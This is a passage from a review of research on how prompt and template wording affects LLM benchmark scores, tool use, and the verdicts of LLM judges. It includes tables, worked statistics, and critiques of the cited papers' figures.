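| Average rank correlation | Option probabilities, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

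If two rankings of four models differ by one swap of neighbours, their correlation is 0.8. An average correlation of 0.92 would result if about three in five pairs of templates gave the same ranking and the rest differed by one such swap. The models likely to swap places are Llama 3.1 and Ministral, whose average scores on ARC-Challenge were less than a point apart.

The last column overstates how stable the rankings are. The commercial models were clearly stronger than the open ones, at least on ARC-Challenge, and adding models that almost always rank highest raises the correlation even if the others keep changing places. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the four open models was only 0.50 when the judge scored the answers, so their ranking still depended heavily on the template. They may have been too close in ability on such hard questions for any ranking to be stable.

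### Evidence that the marking was at fault

The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show that judge models have no special advantage. The fixed rule for MATH extracts the final answer and uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal, so it accepts different ways of writing the same number. With both the rule and the judge, the average rank correlation was 0.96 and accuracy varied little. On NarrativeQA, which has questions about long stories, the rule counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". The judge raised the correlation there from 0.59 to 0.87 (the text of the paper gives the lower figure as 0.40). Of the two datasets, only the one with the crude rule showed high sensitivity, as one would expect if the rule was the cause.

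Hua and colleagues also checked whether the stability depended on their choice of judge. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the rank correlation on ARC-Challenge was 0.96, compared with 0.95 with the original judge, and Gemma 2's standard deviation was again about 0.005. They also tested two older models, which ruled out the explanation that newer models had become steadier. For Llama 2 7B, scoring with a judge lowered the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raised the average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

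Finally, three students marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, making 10,800 judgements in total. Their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67.

These results are strong evidence that crude marking exaggerated the sensitivity of average scores. The judge's verdicts can still depend on the wording of its own instructions, and *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) examines this dependence. But the students marked the replies without a judge and reached similar verdicts, so the judge's errors can't explain most of the stability.

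### Answers that still change

In the human check, the researchers also recorded whether the 12 replies to each question were all correct or all wrong, which shows how much individual answers depended on the template.

| Benchmark (50 questions each) | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
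| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. But the model was right under some templates and wrong under others on 27% of the questions, and on almost half of those from GPQA Diamond. The marking rule can't explain this difference, because people read the replies.

The GPQA figure looks worse than it is because it depends on the number of variants, as do the all-correct scores of Kim and colleagues. Even if each reply independently matched the usual verdict for its question 95% of the time, all 12 would match only 54% of the time. On MATH, each template also came with different worked examples, so wording isn't the only possible cause. The study also reports no repeats of an identical prompt, so some of the changes may be run-to-run variation. But Faghih and colleagues found the same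 pattern with paraphrased questions and free-form answers, with up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases receiving conflicting verdicts.

The claim that modern models are robust to templates therefore holds better for a benchmark average than for a single answer. A tester comparing models can rely on the average if the scoring is good. Someone who asks one difficult question can't assume that another wording would have given the same answer.

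One figure in the paper must also be wrong. The paper reports that Gemma 2's judge-marked accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 0.17 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The range of 12 scores can be at most about 4.9 times their standard deviation, which happens when one score is at each end and the other ten are exactly in the middle. A standard deviation of 0.005 therefore limits the range to about 0.025. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy, since a range of 0.017 is within that limit. The standard deviation is more credible than the range because it was nearly the same with both judges.

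### When the wording decides whether a model uses a tool

In an example from chemistry, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave Qwen3 8B the formula of a molecule in a text notation and asked how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) it contained. The model had a tool that counts them. Under four wordings of the instructions, it called the tool and answered correctly. Under the fifth, it started counting in prose, ran out of tokens without calling the tool, and got the answer wrong. When the researchers put the tool's output in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five.

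They tested six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The questions came from five domains: molecules, graphs (networks of points and connections), music notation, financial tables and mathematics. Questions in the first three domains had four answer options, and those in the other two required a number. Each domain had five wordings of the instructions, none of which mentioned tools. When tools were available, a separate description of them came before the instructions.

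A model given tools writes more text before answering, has to choose whether to call one, and receives new information. To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers ran the same questions and wordings under several conditions.

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| First token | The program reads the option letter from the first token of the reply |
| Answer line | The prompt ends with "ANSWER:", and the program reads the letter that follows |
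| Reasoning | The model writes freely before the answer line |
| Tools | The model can call a tool by writing a line of text, and reads the report before answering |
| Empty tools | The model can make the same calls, but every tool returns "no information" |
| Supplied report | The prompt already contains the report, so the model has no call to make |

Their main measure is the pairwise spread, which is how much the gap between two models changes across wordings:

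pairwise spread = largest value of (accuracy of A − accuracy of B) − smallest value of (accuracy of A − accuracy of B)

Suppose model A scores 80% under one wording and 70% under another. If model B drops from 75% to 65%, A leads by 5 points both times and their pairwise spread is zero. If model C rises from 75% to 78%, A leads C by 5 points under the first wording and trails by 8 under the second, so their pairwise spread is 13 points, or 0.13. A wording that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't affect this measure.

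### Reading the letter in a different place

Before adding any tools, the researchers compared the first-token and answer-line conditions. On graph questions, moving to the answer line cut the median pairwise spread from 0.25 to 0.05. The program was still reading letter probabilities, so this improvement didn't require a judge model. But the change made almost no difference on molecule and music questions. The argument of Hua and colleagues therefore fits the graph results well and the other two domains poorly.

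Qwen3 8B's pairwise spread on graphs may have fallen because the model was unlikely to begin its answer with a letter; it gave the four letters almost no probability as the first token. But the spreads of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B also fell considerably, even though both models gave the letters nearly all the probability. Guo and colleagues suggest adding up the probability of the permitted answers and treating a low total as a warning sign. A low total does reveal a problem, but these two models show that there can also be a problem when the total is high.

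### Higher accuracy and less stable comparisons

For molecules, tools raised average accuracy over the six models from 53% with reasoning alone to 92%. With empty tools, accuracy was 44%, so the gain came from the tools' reports and not from the extra steps.

In molecules, the median pairwise spread was 0.17 with tools and 0.02 with the supplied report, although the researchers had predicted in writing that tools would halve the spread of every pair. Compared with reasoning alone, tools widened the spread in 37 of 60 comparisons (15 pairs of models, each tested with four ways of writing a molecule) and narrowed it in 2. Repeating three full sets of runs in the multiple-choice domains changed no pair's spread by more than 0.019, so run-to-run variation is much too small to explain the result.

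The supplied report raised every model to at least 98% in molecules, which may have left little room for any spread. To test this, the researchers replaced about a quarter of the molecule reports with wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by up to 26 points. The spread still wasn't wider than in the answer-line condition for any pair. It also wasn't wider in music, where the tools were less accurate and the models scored only 57% to 60% with the supplied report.

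With tools, the wording also changed which model scored higher. In both molecules and music, 4 of the 15 pairs of models reversed, meaning that each model led by more than 5 points under at least one wording. No pair reversed this way in any domain in the answer-line or reasoning conditions. Choosing the best model under one wording and using it under the others lowered accuracy by only 3 points on average in music and by less than 1 point elsewhere. A published ranking could therefore be wrong about several pairs and still lead most readers to a good model.

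### The call-frequency identity

A model's accuracy with tools is a weighted average of its accuracy on the questions where it made a call and on those where it didn't. The call frequency is the share of questions with at least one call:

accuracy = accuracy without a call + call frequency × (accuracy after a call − accuracy without a call)

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when it calls the tool and 45% of the time when it doesn't. If it calls the tool on 90% of questions, its accuracy is 0.45 + 0.90 × 0.53 = 0.927. If a new wording reduces this to 60% of questions, its accuracy falls to 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.53 = 0.768. The score drops by about 16 points even though the model's ability in chemistry and the tool's accuracy haven't changed. Another model that scores 85% under both wordings would rank below this one with the first wording and above it with the second.

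The real figures for molecules are similar. When the models called a tool, they were right 97% to 100% of the time under every wording. Phi-4 called one on about half the questions and scored 75% overall, which implies that it got roughly 52% of the other questions right. That is also its accuracy in the answer-line condition, where it had no tools.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that changes in call frequency account for 94% of the variation in the gaps between models for molecules, 75% for graphs and 57% for music. The identity is arithmetic and would hold even if calls had no effect, for example if a model made calls mainly on questions it would have answered correctly anyway. Individual molecule questions provide more direct evidence. In the four models whose call frequency varied most, answers changed between right and wrong on 58% to 63% of the questions where the model made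 a call only some of the time. On the other questions, answers changed in 0.5% to 28% of cases, depending on the model.

### What removed the effect

The researchers then changed the tool set-up in several ways. The table shows how much each model's tool-call frequency varied across the five wordings, and how many of 12 molecule comparisons had a clearly wider spread than in the answer-line condition.

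| Set-up | Qwen3 8B (points) | Phi-4 (points) | Llama 3.1 8B (points) | Comparisons with a wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43 | 27 | 22 | 10 of 12 |
| Second tool description | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 of 12 |
| Third tool description | 34 | 30 | 11 | 9 of 12 |
| First answer without a call refused | 1 | 14 | 21 | 1 of 12 |
| Request for a bare letter removed | 35 | 21 | 8 | 7 of 12 |
| Half of the reports wrong | 42 | 25 | 23 | 0 of 12 |

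The second tool description led all three models to call a tool on at least 94% of the questions, and the extra spread disappeared. With the third description, most of the extra spread remained, so rewriting the description does not reliably remove it.

The native interface worked as well as the second description. In the original set-up, a model calls a tool by writing a line of ordinary text. With a native interface, the model makes the call in a special format that its developer trained it to use, separate from its reply to the user. Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B made a call on essentially every molecule question with their native interfaces. The number of comparisons with a wider spread fell from 10 of 12 to none for molecules, and from 4 of 9 to 1 for graphs.

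Wrong reports are a good test of the explanation, though not a remedy. The models called about as often as before, because nothing indicated in advance that a report would be wrong, but calls helped less. In the illustration above, if half the reports are wrong, accuracy after a call falls from 98% to about 49%, barely better than the 45% without one. The same 30-point drop in call frequency then lowers accuracy by about 1 point instead of 16. The identity predicts that the extra spread should disappear, and it did. Quadrupling the token limit changed almost nothing for Qwen3 8B and Phi-4, so running out of tokens wasn't the main reason they skipped calls.

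Removing the request for a bare letter had very different effects on different models. Every wording in the multiple-choice domains asked for a letter, and "Respond with only the option letter" reduced tool calls the most. Qwen2.5 72B, which the researchers tested separately, made a call on at most 3% of the molecule questions under that wording and on at least 61% under the others. Without the request, it made a call every time. Arguably, this model was following instructions, since a line that calls a tool is not an option letter. If so, the wording didn't fully preserve the meaning of the prompt once tools were available, although it was harmless without them. But this doesn't explain Qwen3 8B or Phi-4, which still varied by more than 20 points without the request. There was also almost no agreement across the six main models in which wordings led to the most calls, so dropping one bad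 wording wouldn't solve the problem for all of them.

### Tools that return only part of the answer

In the tables and mathematics domains, the tools looked up values, did arithmetic or solved equations, and the model had to combine the results. Most models were less accurate with these tools than with reasoning alone. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on tables fell from 55% to 22%.

Tools still widened the spread in a third of the comparisons in these two domains, but call frequency accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the gaps. The gaps may have depended more on which questions received a call, which tool the model chose or what it did with the result. On tables, empty tools widened the spread in 32 of 45 comparisons, compared with 15 for working tools, partly because four of the models kept calling the empty tools until they reached the limit of six calls.

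The native interface was much less effective here. On tables, it reduced the number of comparisons with a wider spread only from 6 of 9 to 4 of 9, and Mistral Small 24B's call frequency still varied from 28% to 90% across the wordings. In mathematics, Qwen3 8B's call frequency varied more with the native interface than without it.

### How far the tool results extend

Like other spreads, the pairwise spread tends to widen with more wordings. When the number of wordings rose from five to ten, the spread grew by a median factor of 2.9 for molecules with tools, compared with 1.1 in the answer-line condition. The five wordings also support few conclusions about other wordings. When the researchers allowed for chance in the choice of wordings as well as questions, the spread remained clearly wider than with reasoning alone in only 6 of the 37 molecule comparisons where it had widened. They call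 these counts exploratory and rely more on the size of the differences and on the changes to the set-up.

They also chose domains where two of the models had shown some sensitivity in a pilot, except for music, which they had used to develop the method, so the results can't show how common the problem is. For molecules and graphs, they wrote tools that answer each question directly, so failing to call a tool lowers the score more than it usually would.

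The results are also limited to open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the main tests didn't use Qwen3 8B's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before replying. Qwen3 8B called a tool on only 12% of the molecule questions with that mode on, compared with 84% with it off. Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or more called tools under almost every wording, while the 4- and 8-billion versions varied. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the older Qwen2.5 72B varied most. Commercial agents generally use native interfaces, so they may avoid the large effect found on the molecule questions. The results on tables and mathematics give less reason for confidence when a task takes several steps.

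## Reworded instructions to a judge model

The judge model that Hua and colleagues used to steady their scores also works from a written prompt. A judge prompt tells the model what to decide, supplies the material to be judged and sets the form of the verdict. To mark a single reply, the judge typically answers yes or no, or gives a score from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. To compare two replies, it picks A or B, or sometimes declares a tie. Some prompts also include a correct answer or a passage of evidence, while others leave the judge to decide without either.

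A program then turns the verdicts into an average score or a share of wins. This figure depends on the framing of both the tested model's prompt and the judge's instructions, so a tester can change it by rewording only the judge's instructions.

### Five wordings of one judging task

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five judge models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2.5, Llama 3.3 70B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model) on 12 datasets. For each judging task, Claude 3 Opus wrote four paraphrases of an existing prompt. Three annotators rated how closely the prompts in each pair matched in the evaluation they asked for, and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

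The researchers measured agreement among the five prompts with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of marks. Five runs of the same prompt gave a kappa of 0.89, so the judges were fairly consistent when the wording didn't change.

| What the judge decides | What it has to compare with | Kappa over five wordings, average of five judges | Lowest and highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
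| Whether evidence supports an answer (1–5) | Evidence passage | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 |
| Whether an answer is correct (1–5) | Correct answer | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 |
| Whether a reply conveys the same content (1–5) | Reference reply | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 |
| Whether a reply is interesting (yes/no) | Nothing | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 |
| Whether a reply is specific (yes/no) | Nothing | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 |
| Whether a reply is understandable (yes/no) | Nothing | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 |
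| General quality (1–10) | Nothing | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Quality of a dialogue reply (yes/no) | Nothing | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 |

The average over these tasks is 0.40. The paper's text describes a fall from 0.89 to 0.24, which doesn't match its table, but both show a large drop. Ten human annotators given reworded instructions reached 0.80 on the same measure and between 0.63 and 0.71 on two related ones.

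Some paraphrases changed the grading criteria as well as the wording. The original prompt for general quality lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as factors to consider. One paraphrase lists coherence, informativeness and the user's needs, and another lists accuracy and completeness. A careful person could give a dull but accurate reply different marks under these instructions, so the low kappa for general quality partly reflects a change in the task. The five correctness prompts are much more alike. They all require the key facts, including numbers and dates, and allow extra information.

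### Four models ranked by five judge prompts

Subasic and colleagues then had one judge score four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus) under each of the five prompts. They used 100 replies per task and averaged the ranking statistics over three separate samples.

| Task | Kendall's tau between prompts | Comparisons in which ranks changed | Changes of the top model, out of 4 |
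|---|---|---|---|
| General quality, everyday dialogue | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| Dialogue quality, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 10% | 1 |
| General quality, persona-based dialogue | 0.80 | 10% | 2 |
| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 | 40% | 2 |
| Correctness, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 43.3% | 3 |

On the SQuAD v2 questions, the ranking was close to arbitrary. A tau of 0.18 means that about 41% of model pairs swapped places between prompts, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and Qwen3.6 Plus from first to fourth. The two figures for SummEval are less consistent with each other, since a tau of 0.64 implies that only about 18% of pairs swapped.

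Each judge's scores were more consistent for correctness than for general quality, yet the correctness ranking was the least stable and one of the general-quality rankings never changed. As in the synonym test by Kostić and colleagues, the order stays the same if every model's scores fall by a similar amount, but a few changed scores can reorder models that are nearly tied. Suppose the four models' average scores are 4.61, 4.60, 4.58 and 4.57. Lowering the first model's score from 5 to 3 on one reply in 100 reduces its average by 0.02 and moves it into second place.

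Subasic and colleagues conclude that the wording of the judge prompt matters more for objective than for subjective evaluation. Near ties are at least as good an explanation, and the ranks alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The ranking test also didn't repeat an identical prompt for comparison.

### Combining the five verdicts

No wording was consistently best. On three datasets with human scores, the original prompt's correlation with those scores ranked third or fourth of the five, but was at most 0.02 below the best. Subasic and colleagues therefore recommend combining the verdicts instead of searching for a better prompt. Their preferred rule, which they call plurality, accepts a score only if more than half of the prompts give it and otherwise discards the item.

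| Correlation with human scores | Original prompt | Average of five prompts | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The plurality column overstates the method's benefit because it leaves out the hardest items. On tasks with more than two possible scores, a majority of the prompts agreed in only 59% of cases. The average uses every item, so its gains of 0.05 to 0.12 are a fairer estimate. These gains may come partly from judging five times rather than from varying the wording. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with repeats of one prompt, the check that Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares made when they averaged over option orders.

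Five calls per item are expensive, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the plurality. If it predicts a match, the program stops after one call. They report a reduction from 5 calls to 1.99, but the calculation assumes that every first verdict matches the plurality. The program stops after one call for 69% of the verdicts that match and only 15% of those that don't. On tasks with more than two scores, the original prompt matched the plurality 44% of the time, so about 39% of items would stop early (0.44 × 0.69 + 0.56 × 0.15). The researchers' other figures then imply an average of about 3 calls, a reduction of 40% instead of 60%.

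### Asking the opposite question

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked the judge about each item twice, once for a property and once for its negation, for example "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?". A consistent judge answers yes to one and no to the other. The inconsistency rate is the share of items for which the two verdicts contradict each other.

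The four tasks were to decide whether an answer is true, whether a text is toxic, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a reply gives real help with a forbidden goal. The last is a common way to score jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The jailbreak task had 300 items, and the others had 1,000 each. The judges wrote out their reasoning before answering.

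| Family | Judges tested | Lowest average inconsistency | Highest average inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4 | 5.7% (GPT-5 mini) | 7.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 6 | 7.0% (72B) | 59.5% (3B) |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 7.9% (3.3 70B) | 66.3% (3.2 1B) |

A judge that answered at random would contradict itself half the time. The 1-billion-parameter Llama and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models did worse because they often gave the same answer to a question and its negation. Larger models were much more consistent, but an average can hide a failure on one task. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4.3% of the grammar items and 70.9% of the toxicity items.

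GPT-5 averaged 5.8%, but its rate for jailbreaks was 10.7%, or 32 of the 300 replies. A safety team that counts successful jailbreaks could therefore get a noticeably different total by asking whether each reply avoids giving help. Some of these contradictions may be reasonable, because a reply that gives vague, partial help is hard to classify, and a cautious judge might answer no to both questions.

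The direction of the errors differed between families. All four GPT judges leaned toward "no", by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, and all four Llama judges leaned toward "yes", by 0.2 to 2.4. Qwen models went both ways. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to properties of each family, such as its training, though the leanings are small and were measured on four models per family.

### Separating wording from the judge's own noise

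Neither study measures what rewording costs after allowing for the noise in each judge's verdicts on each task. JudgeSense, the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, was built to do this. Its 880 items cover four tasks, and each item goes to the judge under two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". The judge also sees each prompt a second time, unchanged. The measure is

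cost of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical prompts

A result of −0.05 means rewording changed the verdict on 5 more items in 100 than repetition did. The measure doesn't use the correct answers, so a good result, like a low flip rate, doesn't show that the judge is right.

| Task | Form of verdict | Agreement lost to rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1–5 | 18.1 |
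| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes/no | 5.7 |
| Which reply people preferred | A/B | 4.5 |
| Which passage is more relevant | A/B | 3.4 |

These are averages over up to 24 of the 25 judges. The judges come from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek but not OpenAI. Models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so the researchers treated each developer as a single cluster when calculating uncertainty. With that correction, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 2 points. The researchers chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

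The five-point scale explains much of the result for coherence. Merging the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most disagreements were also between neighbouring scores. Even the best judge matched the human score only 45% of the time, and always answering "4" would have matched it 35% of the time.

Subtracting the noise makes a noisy judge look less sensitive to wording than it is. Suppose a judge says "yes" with probability p under one wording and q under the other. For a yes/no verdict, the expected measured effect of rewording is then −(p − q)². If rewording turns a certain yes into a certain no, the effect is −1. If it turns a 70% chance of yes into a 30% chance, the more likely verdict still reverses, but the effect is only −0.16. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 0.2 points on coherence, but it gave the same verdict on identical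 prompts only 63% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave results out of the averages when this self-agreement is below 90%.

The same thing happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 ran inside an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty. On coherence, agreement between answers to identical prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the apparent loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4. A tester should therefore measure a judge in the set-up where it will be used, and check its self-agreement before interpreting the loss from rewording.

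Newer models weren't always better, although Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same coherence score under both wordings 84% of the time, compared with 69% for an older Gemini Flash. Among three Qwen3 judges with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger models weren't consistently better. Hwang and colleagues found much more clearly that larger models did better, but their models went down to 1 billion parameters, and handling a negation is a different skill from ignoring a synonym.

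No person or independent model checked whether JudgeSense's forty pairs of instructions call for the same judgement. The published templates are short and similar, so this is less worrying than it would be for the general-quality prompts in the study by Subasic and colleagues.

### Which reply comes first

Judges that compare two replies can also favour one because of its position. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study of twelve judges and more than 100,000 verdicts, which found that the strength of this preference is a stable property of each model and matters most when the replies are close in quality.

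The first version of JudgeSense had flaws in its prompts that distorted the results. It put the correct candidate first in every comparison, so a judge that always answered "A" appeared perfectly accurate and consistent. A factuality template also reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every judge look less stable. The researchers withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark.

The new version presents every pair in both orders, so always answering "A" now gives an accuracy of 50%. The typical judge chose the first candidate 52% of the time for relevance and 50% for preference, so most of the judges have no strong general preference for the first position. Order could still change some verdicts, because opposite preferences in different pairs could cancel out, as JEV's gains and losses did.

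### Preference cycles

A judge can also give inconsistent verdicts when the wording stays the same. It can prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no ranking of the replies fits. Developers who use a judge's comparisons to train another model need a ranking that fits the verdicts, or scores that imply one.

*Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. For each question, the judge compares every pair of candidate replies. The program draws an arrow from the winner to the loser, or no arrow if they tie. If following the arrows can lead back to the starting reply, the set contains a cycle.

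cycle rate = sets of replies with at least one cycle / all sets

The researchers tested Qwen3 32B under several judge prompts on RewardBench 2, in which each question has one good reply and three worse ones, making six pairs to compare. They measured accuracy on the three pairs that include the good reply. A judge that picked winners at random would produce a cycle in 62.5% of these four-reply sets.

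| Judge prompt | Instruction about ties | Accuracy (%) | Cycle rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2: long list of weighted criteria | Prefer a clear winner | 85.7 | 6.7 |
| P5: a few lines | Prefer a clear winner | 84.2 | 6.3 |
| P3: four criteria in order of priority | Name a winner whenever possible | 82.0 | 5.7 |
| P4: the same four criteria | When in doubt, choose a tie | 76.8 | 2.3 |

More accurate prompts produced more cycles, with a correlation of 0.98. Liu and colleagues describe this trade-off as a fundamental dilemma in writing judge prompts, but the correlation is based on only four prompts and one judge. The pattern also doesn't hold across judges in the same study, where GPT-5 was the most accurate and had relatively few cycles.

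Ties probably explain most of it. P3 and P4 differ almost only in their rule on ties. A tie removes an arrow, which leaves fewer ways to form a cycle. It also counts as a wrong answer, because the judge hasn't named the good reply as the winner. More ties therefore lower both figures.

Suppose a judge gets 85 of 100 comparisons right. When it is told to declare a tie if in doubt, it gets 77 right and 8 wrong, and declares 15 ties. Its accuracy falls from 85% to 77%, but it is right in 91% of the cases where it names a winner. One would need to count ties separately from wrong winners to find out whether P4 made Qwen3 a worse judge.

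A low cycle rate can also come from a bad judge. If a program always lists the earlier reply first, a judge that always picks the reply listed first will prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, and never produce a cycle.

Liu and colleagues also used the verdicts from each prompt to train a 14-billion-parameter model, then scored it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. When they trained on each reply's share of wins, P4 gave the best result (51.4) despite its low accuracy, while P2, the most accurate prompt, gave 51.0. This difference is tiny, and it is even less reliable because each score is the highest from any point in two training runs. Removing the fewest verdicts needed to break the cycles raised the result under all four prompts, by 0.6 to 1.5 points.

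### Does a correct answer make the judge steadier?

A judge given the correct answer should depend less on how its instructions are worded, since it only has to compare two texts. The averages from Subasic and colleagues partly support this. Kappa was 0.47 for correctness and 0.69 for support by evidence, compared with 0.26 to 0.39 for tasks that asked for an opinion.

However, a reference text wasn't enough by itself. Judges that compared a reply with a reference reply reached 0.39, no better than when they decided whether a reply was interesting. Asking how much of the same information a reply conveys leaves more room for interpretation than asking whether it contains the right date. The benefit of supplying the correct answer also depended on the judge. GPT-OSS-120b reached 0.85, but the Qwen3 model reached only 0.20, less than half its own figure for general quality.

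JudgeSense asks the judge whether factual statements are true or false without showing it the correct answers, so it has to decide from memory. Rewording the instructions reduced agreement slightly more on this task than on the question of which reply people preferred. The steadiness in the other study may therefore come from seeing the correct answer rather than from the question being objective. None of these studies gave the same judge the same items with and without the correct answer, so the effect of supplying it can't be separated from the effects of differences in the tasks, the scales and the closeness of the paraphrases.

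## Picking the best of twenty prompts

A team that tests twenty prompts usually keeps the one with the highest score and reports that score as the accuracy to expect. Keeping that prompt is often reasonable, but its score probably overstates its accuracy, because it may have scored highest partly by luck in which questions were on the test. This selection bias is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

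### How far the winner's score is too high

Suppose that twenty prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, meaning that each would get 70% right over an unlimited supply of similar questions. A tester tries each one on 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is about 1.87 on average. The winner should therefore score about

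70 + 1.87 × 4.6 = 78.6%

On new questions it would fall back to 70% on average, since no prompt is really better than the others.

This calculation treats the errors as independent, as if each prompt had its own 100 questions. In practice, the prompts usually share the same questions. An easy sample raises all the scores together, so it doesn't help any one prompt win. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts affects which one wins. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of that part is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole error. At a correlation of 0.5, the winner should score about 76.1%. For two prompts with 70% accuracy, this correlation means that exactly one of them is right on 21% of the questions.

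| Equally good prompts tried | Expected overstatement, 100 separate questions each (points) | 100 shared questions, correlation 0.5 (points) | 400 shared questions, correlation 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 8.1 | 4.1 |

Real prompts differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. Leaving out a term for errors that all the candidates share, it is

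overstatement = share of the variance in scores that is noise × standard deviation of the scores × expected maximum

Suppose the true accuracies are spread around 70% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the same as the noise, and the errors are independent. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and half of their variance is noise. The winning prompt should score about 82% and have a true accuracy of about 76%. Choosing it gains the tester about 6 points over a typical prompt, so it would be wrong to promise the 12-point gain in measured score.

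### The same twenty prompts on five sets of questions

In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) checked how often the same prompt scores highest when the questions change. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU, varying the phrasing, the guidance on how to reason and the required form of the answer. They tested the prompts on three open models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters. For each task, they drew five random sets of 50 questions, five of 100 and five of 200. They used the same questions for all 20 prompts within a set, and the models always chose the most probable next token.

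| Results with 200 questions per set | Average Spearman's rho between sets | Sets won by the most frequent winner | Different winners in five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.88 | 40% | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.60 | 20% | 5 |
| Phi-3 mini, GSM8K | 0.91 | 40% | 3 |
| Phi-3 mini, MMLU | 0.82 | 60% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.67 | 60% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.86 | 40% | 4 |

Even with 200 questions, the prompt that won most often did so in only one to three of the five sets. For Mistral on MMLU, a different prompt won each set.

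Three different prompts won for Phi-3 on GSM8K, even though the rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Du and colleagues explain that the evaluations reliably identified the poor prompts, but the good ones scored too closely to separate. The numbers of winners fit this explanation. If five prompts were exactly tied at the top and each set picked one at random, five sets would produce 3.4 different winners on average. A team that picks any prompt from such a group loses little accuracy, although the winning score is still too high.

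The first-place figures are very noisy because there were only five sets of each size. For Mistral on GSM8K, one prompt won four of the five sets with 100 questions, but no prompt won more than two of the five with 200. The rank correlations are more informative because they use all 20 prompts, and they rose with the number of questions for every model and task.

Du and colleagues also write that rankings were more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but their table supports this only for Qwen. For Mistral and Phi-3, the rankings agreed more closely on GSM8K at all three sizes.

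### A rule that penalises uncertainty

To make the choice less dependent on luck, Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest mean:

lower confidence bound = mean score − z × (standard deviation of the scores) / √(number of sets)

They set z to 1. Suppose one prompt averages 72% over four sets with a standard deviation of 8 points, and another averages 71% with a standard deviation of 2. The prompts' lower bounds are 72 − 8/2 = 68 and 71 − 2/2 = 70, so the rule picks the second prompt even though the first has the higher mean.

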